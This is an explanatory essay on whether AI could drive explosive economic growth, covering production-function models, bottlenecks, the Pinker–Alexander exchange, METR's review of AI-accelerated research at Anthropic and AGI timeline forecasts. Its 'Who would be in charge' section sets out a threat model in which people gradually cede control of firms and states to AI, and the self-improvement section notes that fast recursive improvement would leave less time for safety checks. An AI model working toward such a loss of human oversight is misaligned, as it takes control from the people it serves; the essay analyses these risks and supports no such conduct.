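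The clearest difference between an AI and a human worker is that the AI can be copied. Raising and educating an engineer takes about twenty years, and the next engineer takes another twenty. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as it has computers for. Each copy still needs hardware and electricity, so unless the programs became more efficient, the supply of mental work would grow only as fast as the supply of chips and power.

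As a hypothetical example of reinvestment, suppose $30,000 of hardware can do the work of an accountant who earns $60,000 a year, and uses $5,000 of electricity a year. After a year, the owner has earned $55,000, enough to buy a second machine and keep $25,000. The price of accounting would fall as the machines multiplied, so the owner would have to move them into other work. Steam engines also helped produce more steam engines by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal. But mining more coal also required more miners, who could not be manufactured like machines.

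Most objections concern the premise about essential tasks. The mathematics shows why so much depends on it.

### What follows when money can buy labour

Economists often describe a country's output with this production function:

*Y = A K^a L^(1−a)*

*Y* is a year's output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software), *L* is labour, and *A* is total factor productivity. The exponent *a* is capital owners' share of income, about 0.4 in many rich countries.

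If a country doubles its capital but not its workforce, output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 32 per cent. Doubling the capital again brings another 32 per cent but costs twice as much. The cost of replacing worn-out capital also doubles each time. Eventually all investment goes on replacement, and output per person can then grow only if *A* grows. Doubling capital and labour together would double output, but a country can't buy more workers the way it buys more machines.

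If machines can do everything that workers do, it can. Savings then buy labour as well as capital, and output rises in proportion to the total value of machines, *W*. If each dollar's worth of machines yields *B* dollars of output a year, the growth rate is:

*g = sB − d*

Here *s* is the share of output that people reinvest and *d* is the share of the machines that wears out each year. Nothing in this equation makes growth slow to a stop, even if nobody invents anything again.

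Growth could still be slow. The economy today produces roughly 30 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. If people reinvest a quarter of output and 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year, growth is 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.05, or 2.5 per cent. For growth of 30 per cent, *B* would have to be 1.40, nearly five times as high. Chips also wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, and if 20 per cent of the machines were lost each year, *B* would have to be 2. Replacing labour removes the ceiling on growth, but explosive growth also requires machine workers that cost very little compared with the value of what they produce.

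An economy growing at 30 per cent a year doubles every 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). After 25 years it is about 700 times its original size, while one growing at 3 per cent a year has about doubled.

Productivity would probably rise too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled economies in which machines take over both ordinary production and research. Higher productivity raises *B*, so the growth rate rises. In some of their cases, growth speeds up forever but output stays finite at every date, while in others output becomes infinite on a particular date. If output doubled in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5 and so on, it would double infinitely many times within 40 years. No real economy can do that, so the model no longer describes a real economy by that date.

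Raising *B* from 0.30 to 1.40 would also take more than 150 years if productivity kept growing at about 1 per cent a year. Explosive growth within decades therefore needs either cheap machine labour from the start or much faster progress in making it cheap. The price of computing has historically fallen far faster than 1 per cent a year, which makes such growth more plausible. But Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

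Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, describes a loop that may have accelerated growth for most of history: more food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, so greater wealth no longer led to a larger population. AI could restore it by allowing wealth to be spent on creating more AI workers and researchers. This explanation fits the long-run growth figures, but those from before 1800 are largely guesswork, and it is hard to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps.

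In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. They considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. But they concluded only that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, and that nobody should be highly confident of it.

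### How one slow task holds back the rest

In the production function above, more of one input can fairly easily make up for a shortage of another, which isn't true of many real activities. For example, a restaurant with a thousand times more cooking capacity but the same two waiters will not serve many more dinners.

Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, each with a productivity of 1, and total output is their harmonic mean:

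*Y* = 2 ÷ (1/*x* + 1/*y*)

At the start, output is 2 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1. If AI makes the first task a thousand times more productive, output becomes 2 ÷ (0.001 + 1), or 1.998. A thousandfold improvement in half of the economy almost doubles total output, and even a millionfold improvement would not quite double it.

The result depends heavily on the kind of average. The same improvement multiplies output by about 32 with a geometric mean, which the production function uses, and by about 500 with an ordinary average. Economists express the difference through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change. It is 0.5 for the harmonic mean and 1 for the geometric mean. Nobody knows what it would be in an economy where AI did most of the work, since no such economy has existed.

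The calculation also assumes that workers stay on the same task. If most of them move from the improved task to the other one, output rises 3.8 times. Moving becomes more valuable as AI reaches more of the economy.

| Share of tasks made 1,000 times more productive | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 90 per cent | 9.9 times | 61 times |
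| 99 per cent | 91 times | 586 times |
| 100 per cent | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

*Output compared with the starting level, using a harmonic mean of equally important tasks.*

If workers do not move between tasks, automating the last 1 per cent of tasks matters more than automating the first 99 per cent. The argument for unlimited growth therefore depends on AI doing every essential task.

But AI could transform human life without producing unlimited growth. If AI reached 90 per cent of tasks over ten years, output would rise almost tenfold even if no one changed jobs. Growth would average about 26 per cent a year over that decade, then slow again. Erdil and Besiroglu count such a burst as one of three ways AI could bring explosive growth. Bottlenecks limit how far the burst can go, but that limit may be very high.

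Aghion, Jones and Jones use bottlenecks to explain why two centuries of automation have not made economic growth explode. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that services such as live music become relatively expensive because they are hard to speed up. Machines made farming enormously more productive, so food became cheap and farming shrank as a share of the economy. People now spend most of their money on things that machines have improved less. Overall economic growth therefore comes to depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve.

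In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fit a model with bottlenecks to American data. In the model, automation makes growth accelerate over the next 75 years, but output is only about 4 per cent higher in 2040, and about 19 per cent higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. These effects are small even though the model allows machines to take over research as well as production. However, the model bases its pace on past automation, when machines took over one kind of work at a time. People who expect explosive growth think AI will break with that pattern, so they would dispute the model's reliance on past data more than its mathematics.

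### Whether machines could take over the slow tasks too

The natural reply is that a bottleneck gives people a reason to automate it. In the two-task economy, the slow task holds back everything else, so its price rises and anyone who can speed it up can profit. If AI can do research, some of that research will go into robots that wait tables. A task that is difficult to automate in 2026 may be easy after AI systems have done the equivalent of a million years of human work on it.

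The reply is convincing for tasks that are slow because they require skill, such as plumbing or nursing. It is weaker where physical processes cause the delay, as in clinical trials. More researchers could choose better experiments and run more of them at once, but they couldn't make a five-year trial much shorter.

Energy also limits growth. The world uses about 19 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much from sunlight. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 35 years. Economic growth that fast could therefore not last long on Earth unless output came to need much less energy. But 20 years of 30 per cent growth would multiply output by 190, so this limit still leaves room for a transformation.

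Laws can keep people in jobs that machines could do. A country could require human judges, doctors or company directors for as long as its voters wanted them. Such a rule holds back growth only if the task is essential and the person slows it down, and a director who signs whatever the software produces doesn't slow it down much. Erdil and Besiroglu list the strength of the regulatory response among the questions they couldn't settle.

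Some customers also value having a human do the work. Chess programs have been stronger than any person for decades, but people still prefer to watch human champions. If everything else became cheap, people might spend most of their income on human teachers, musicians and priests, whose numbers would hardly grow. Measured economic growth would then slow, even though food, housing and medicine could be far more plentiful than before.

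In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) divides work into bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which the economy can do without. In his model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, people may keep some of the supplementary work, and output grows in step with computing power. The model assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, so it isn't evidence that they will. It does show that people could still have jobs after growth no longer depends on their work, so the argument could still hold even if some jobs remain human.

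### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Some critics reject the idea of greater-than-human intelligence before considering economics. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in public in the autumn of 2026. Alexander is a psychiatrist who co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast in which AI exterminates humanity. On 20 September he challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates before an audience reward clever remarks over truth. Most of the exchange concerns human extinction, but their disagreement about intelligence also bears directly on whether AI could transform human life.

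Pinker thinks that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to dull humans, clever humans and then an all-knowing machine. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) responds to a passage in which he instead describes any intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others". Pinker adds that no such system can know more about the world than observation and experiment allow.

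Alexander replies that his argument doesn't depend on such a grand claim. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point these models will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to think it will stop just below the human level.

Alexander also reviews Pinker's predictions about AI. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected larger models to answer this correctly, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered it correctly. In 2023, Pinker noted that models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he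 doubted that they would improve exponentially. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, he has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

This record counts against Pinker as a forecaster, but it doesn't refute his account of intelligence. A mechanism that is good at some problems can become good at many more, and he could have underestimated how many a language model would learn to solve.

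Alexander also points to evidence that people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, a pattern psychologists call *g*, or general intelligence. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, in primates and across animal species. Alexander sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

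The correlation among models is evidence that abilities spread from one area to another. But it is weaker evidence than the correlation among people, because newer models have had more data, more computing power and more training of every kind. This would improve separate abilities together even if they had little to do with each other. A correlation also gives no unit of measurement, so it can show that one model is more capable than another, but not that it is twice as capable.

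Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* presses this point against Sam Altman, who wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. That formula makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which nobody has shown. Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of successive models to a preschooler, a schoolchild and a clever teenager has the same defect, since growing up is a series of different changes rather than progress along one line. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has gone further and warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Unlike "a thousand times faster", "a thousand times smarter" does not yet have a clear meaning.

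The labour argument doesn't depend on any such scale, only on a list of tasks and the cost of having a machine do each one. Five hundred narrow programs that together covered every essential task would replace labour as thoroughly as one general mind. In her satire on the dispute, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Hollis Robbins asks, "Smarter at what?" For economic growth, the answer would have to be every task essential to production. Pinker's claim that every system is bad at some problems would block the argument only if one of those problems were essential and no other machine could solve it.

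His point about observation is more damaging, since even a million copies of a brilliant chemist have to wait for a reaction to finish. Greater intelligence may also bring diminishing benefits in many areas. Hanania published an earlier exchange with Pinker, *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, that grew out of an article on such diminishing returns. But diminishing returns weaken the labour argument less than they weaken fears of an all-powerful machine. Most jobs need someone competent and available, so cheap copies of a competent worker could change the economy even if genius added little.

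Pinker mainly argues against a much faster and stranger future than the one the growth models describe. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) begins his reply of 23 November with the ending of "AI 2027", in which the Dow Jones index passes one million, about twenty times its present level, before the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Share prices can jump when investors expect higher profits, but output growing at 30 per cent a year would take more than eleven years to increase twentyfold. Someone could agree with Pinker that this story is preposterous and still expect AI to replace most human labour by 2050.

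### Human work after labour stops being scarce

If machines could do all essential work, people might still have jobs, but the price of AI would limit what they could charge. If AI could do an hour of work that pays a person $40 for $2 of computing, and the result needed no checking, a person doing the same work couldn't charge much more than $2 an hour. Restrepo reaches a similar result for the whole economy, in which wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

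Total pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If output rose a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, total wages would still rise by two thirds, but almost all the new income would go to whoever owned the machines. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that wages could rise for a long time or collapse, depending on whether people always have some harder task left to move to.

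OpenAI's *the participation economy* gives a more comfortable picture, much like Narayanan and Kapoor's, in which people direct the work and take responsibility for the results. Human attention remains scarce but accomplishes more. This may well describe the next few years. But human attention would also be a bottleneck on growth, because if every important decision has to wait for a person, output can't grow much faster than people can decide.

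### Who would be in charge

*The Silent Consensus* (OpenAI, November 2026) considers what happens if companies find that wait too expensive. The essay comes from a lecture that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave at Harvard on 22 October. OpenAI published it as his own view, not the company's.

Ball asks readers to imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the money and run the factories. If human involvement only slows a business down, this company will outperform rivals whose human staff use AI as a tool. Its managers and owners then have a strong incentive to stop interfering, and competition pushes other firms to do the same. If this happens throughout the world economy, people gradually give up control of commerce without anyone deciding that they should. Ball calls the expectation that human primacy will end this way the "silent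 consensus". He thinks it is the most common view of how institutions will end up, but his claim is hard to check because people rarely state this view aloud.

He leaves open whether people would be well off. Machines that valued human beings might support them in great comfort, a few people might hold nearly all the wealth and power, or everyone might lose influence together. He objects to all three because people would no longer run the world.

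People who let AI manage their companies would not necessarily lose control of them. Millions of shareholders already receive dividends from companies whose decisions they never look at. An owner who lets an AI run the firm keeps a legal claim on its profits and the right to replace the AI. But that right gives the owner little control if they no longer understand the business and every possible replacement is another AI.

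Ball also suggests that markets might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Under the growth equation, this could happen without machines having bank accounts. When people reinvest a quarter of output, they have three quarters left to consume. Firms that compete to grow fastest will want to reinvest more. If the reinvested share reached 90 per cent, most of the economy would be making chips, power stations and factories for other machines, even if people legally owned all of it.

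Governments might also stop depending on people. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, points out that rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials willing to obey, and taxpayers willing to pay. That gave ordinary people some power even where they had no vote. If autonomous weapons did the fighting and data centres produced the revenue, a government could manage without people's cooperation. This danger could arise before AI can do all mental work, since a state could automate its police long before anyone automated its lawyers.

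The growth models leave all this out because they measure output, not who is in control. It is still a strong reason to call such a change transformative, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed which people held power but left it with people.

Ball's answer in the lecture was what he calls "human chauvinism", the view that people built civilisation and are entitled to keep running it. Wang has similarly said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* agrees with the aim but finds the programme unattractive. By its account, Ball would restrict knowledge of the most dangerous systems to a trusted few, use incentives to steer companies away from building them, and perhaps nationalise the industry. The reviewer fears that this would give a few firms a monopoly, probably including Ball's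 employer. Any such plan also faces the pressure Ball himself describes, because a country that insists on human decisions may fall behind one that doesn't.

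## Whether AI can speed up its own development

The growth models describe what would happen once machines could replace human labour, but not when that will be. The main reason to expect it within years, not decades, is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the worry that each model will arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to check that it is safe before it starts helping to build the next one.

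### From Good and Vinge to a growth rate

In a 1965 paper, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In a 1993 passage that Noahpinion quotes, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that advances in automation bring such military and economic advantages that outlawing those advances would only ensure that someone else got them first. He expected the explosion, which he called the Singularity, between 2005 and 2030.

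Good's argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each one would take to design. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, machines could keep improving themselves forever, but more and more slowly.

In a simple model, *A* is the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of computers can do with it, and *E* is the research effort that goes into improving it. The model assumes that *A* rises each month by an amount proportional to *E^r*. If effort keeps doubling at a steady pace, *A* eventually doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort.

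Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Effort then rises in step with *A*, so the monthly rise in *A* is proportional to *A^r*. Dividing by *A* gives its growth rate:

*growth rate of A ∝ A^(r−1)*

Each software doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
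|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6.5 years | 30 years |

*Time for AI software to improve, if the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make it about a thousand times better.*

At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than 7.7 years, however many doublings there are, so the model must fail before then. But growth accelerates gradually at first. The second doubling takes more than ten months, and someone watching might see nothing unusual.

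The starting pace matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling took three months instead of twelve, every time in the table would be a quarter as long. Even at *r* = 0.7, where progress slows down, software would still become a thousand times better in less than eight years.

The model leaves out experiments. AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to test their ideas, because researchers usually find out whether a new training method works by training an AI with it. A laboratory that has ten times as many ideas but can run only the same number of experiments will not progress ten times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that some improvements may appear only in larger models, so developers with a fixed supply of chips might never discover them. Any task also requires some minimum amount of computation, so *r* can't stay above 1 forever, though nobody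 knows how far away that limit is.

### What the companies measure

No AI company has reached the model's starting point, where AI does all the research. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its language model, Claude, had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The share in February was under 1 per cent. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason to treat these figures with caution.

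Even if the figure of 26 per cent is accurate, it does not measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger.

OpenAI published its own account, "Research acceleration", in the same month. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher that can advance the field.

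Companies also measure AI's effect by the amount of code their engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports eight times as many lines per engineer per day, though the company admits this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Writing code is also only part of research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

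Thomas Kwa tried to convert the figure for code into one for research in a July 2026 note for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, then under a production function like the one economists use for labour and capital, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old. If it takes four lines to do what one used to do, the same formula gives 1.4 times as much research. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

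Controlled trials have found much smaller gains, but with older models. METR (2026) measured how long open-source programmers took to complete their tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. In a later trial, programmers from the first study took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both results are consistent with no effect. The true gain could be much larger, because some of the programmers and tasks that AI helps most never entered the experiment.

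Self-reported gains are larger. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, but that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, presumably because some of the extra work was worth less. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

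Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that for even an earlier, smaller claim to be true, Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in programming. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, thought this very unlikely. A company can also speed up much less than its staff do, since they all wait for the same chips and reviewers.

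### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's review inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

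The main measurement uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

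The figure of 1.9 depends on the method used. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the 1.9 falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress has sped up for good or whether part of the apparent speedup was a one-time jump. Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from three unreleased models. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise did not change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits the points quite well. A lasting increase in pace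 might show that AI was improving itself, but a jump that came from building a larger model would not.

METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that the computing power used in training runs has not been growing faster than before. That rules out one explanation Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Mythos was still a single data point. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

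That last inference isn't secure, because new training methods can speed up progress for a long time without requiring AI to do the research. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that models that reason at length before answering brought a one-off jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These models arrived alongside heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward success.

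In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, which would leave about 1.15 times from other causes. Lifland and colleagues belong to the group behind "AI 2027", and their new estimate puts Anthropic five months ahead of that scenario. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies the question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

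Outsiders can't check the guess of 80 per cent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important number in the dispute.

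The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

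Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judges it plausible that the models of mid-July had already passed that threshold.

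On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. Anthropic had a reason to appear to be progressing quickly, because it was about to sell shares to the public, but it also had a reason to delay the announcement, because its policy calls for stronger security and monitoring by the time it reaches the threshold.

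### Whether a faster pace leads to a still faster one

While AI is taking over research tasks from people, a laboratory can double its pace without starting an explosion. Progress can speed up during this period even if *r* is below 1, because each newly automated task adds a large amount of effort. After AI has taken over all the tasks, what happens depends on *r*. Davidson therefore became much more confident that full automation will come soon, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow.

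He divides the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. METR's findings suggest that the first stage is stronger than he had thought. They are less informative about the second, in which scarce computing power could make extra labour less useful. A doubling of pace means that this bottleneck has not yet prevented faster progress, but it still could. METR saw no sign that a lack of chips, data or new algorithms would block progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the review and isn't confident in that conclusion.

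In September 2026, before METR's report, Ramez Naam argued in a guest post on Noahpinion that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. He pointed to OpenAI data showing that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. He also argued that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the last, that faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money, and that progress had not yet sped up.

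METR's report is evidence against Naam's last point, although he could not have seen the unreleased models it covers. His first point is still persuasive. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI working alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models. METR also heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. If a researcher has to check an agent's work every few hours, the number of researchers still limits how many agents a company can use well.

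Naam's points about diminishing returns and rising costs are harder to judge. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose model suggested that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, also showed that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. But costs would rise even in an explosion. In the simple model, each time software doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort. That is 1.78 times as much at *r* = 1.2 and 2.69 times at *r* = 0.7. Each doubling also supplies twice as much effort, so progress speeds up in the first case and slows down in the second.

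Garicano and Imas would therefore need to show that the effort required more than doubles each time AI's ability to do research doubles. Showing that AI progress is becoming more expensive isn't enough, because nobody knows how much research ability a given rise on a capability index adds. Davidson thinks a moderate rise has recently brought a large increase in research ability.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

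Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to master AI research much as it mastered mathematics. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI surpasses the best humans within a few years wherever it can practise thousands of times and people can check its answers. Patel thinks AI research has these properties. He also thinks much of it consists of easy discoveries nobody has had time to make, which a tireless system familiar with many neighbouring fields should be good at finding.

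Some of Anthropic's results fit this argument. The company regularly tests how much faster each new model can make a piece of training code run. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, though these are Anthropic's own figures and nobody has audited them. It is easy to train models on this kind of task because a computer can run and time the code immediately.

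Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. It would work about ten times as fast, and for all 168 hours of the week instead of the usual 40, which gives a factor of 42. But this estimate counts only the time spent thinking and writing code. A computer can often check a formal proof in seconds, whereas an experiment on a new way to train models may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

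The comparison with mathematics is therefore strongest for problems that a laboratory can test cheaply, such as making existing code run faster. It is weaker for deciding which large training run to attempt next, because a company gets few chances to practise. Patel's critics would have to show that these decisions account for most of the progress, and so far they have not.

### If progress only stays steady

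Noah Smith thinks the dispute matters less than it seems. If AI keeps improving at its present steady rate, he expects it to surpass people in most areas, including physical work done by robots, within relatively few years. Nobody considers even the recent leap in mathematics an intelligence explosion.

He also doubts that the dispute should guide policy. If there is a level of capability that sets off an explosion, slowing AI progress by half would only delay it, for example from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could achieve one. But this argument is weaker than he makes it sound, because five more years could matter a great deal to a government trying to write safety rules or a company trying to learn how to control its models.

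The simple model supports his main point. If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* = 0.7, AI software would still become 32 times better in about eight years, not counting any gains from more chips. Someone who rejects the intelligence explosion could therefore still expect AI to transform life within decades.

However, if Naam is right about costs, companies have to spend exponentially more to maintain steady progress, and investors may not keep paying. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes a future in which shortages of energy and chips slow the trend, although the company considers this unlikely. AI that does research cheaply could make up for slower growth in spending and help Smith's steady progress last, even if it never caused an explosion.

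## When forecasters expect it, and how past forecasts did

Recent forecasts put human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to 2098. Much of that gap exists because forecasters were predicting different kinds of machines under different conditions. The rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. People have made public forecasts about this for sixty years, long enough to check which mistakes they tend to make.

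### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of experts (AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders) and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting tournaments). They answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI. A commercial system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

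AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. They answered in December 2024, before most of the models now in use came out. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042. The survey series defines this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

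In late July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. The requirements for a single system include passing a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assembling a complicated model car. The forecast for a "weakly general" system, which doesn't need a robot body, was August 2028.

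The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", updated its forecasts in August 2026. Its main milestone was the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group's simplest model extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. If the speed-up is now *u*, an automated coder requires a speed-up of *U*, and the quantity *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then:

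*months to an automated coder* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", put *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *d* at 5 months. Those values imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date would be only a year later. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, the date would be early 2030. The forecast therefore depends more on whether AI's usefulness keeps growing exponentially than on how useful it is today.

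| Forecasters | Answered | What they dated | Condition | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests, including a physical one | None | 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
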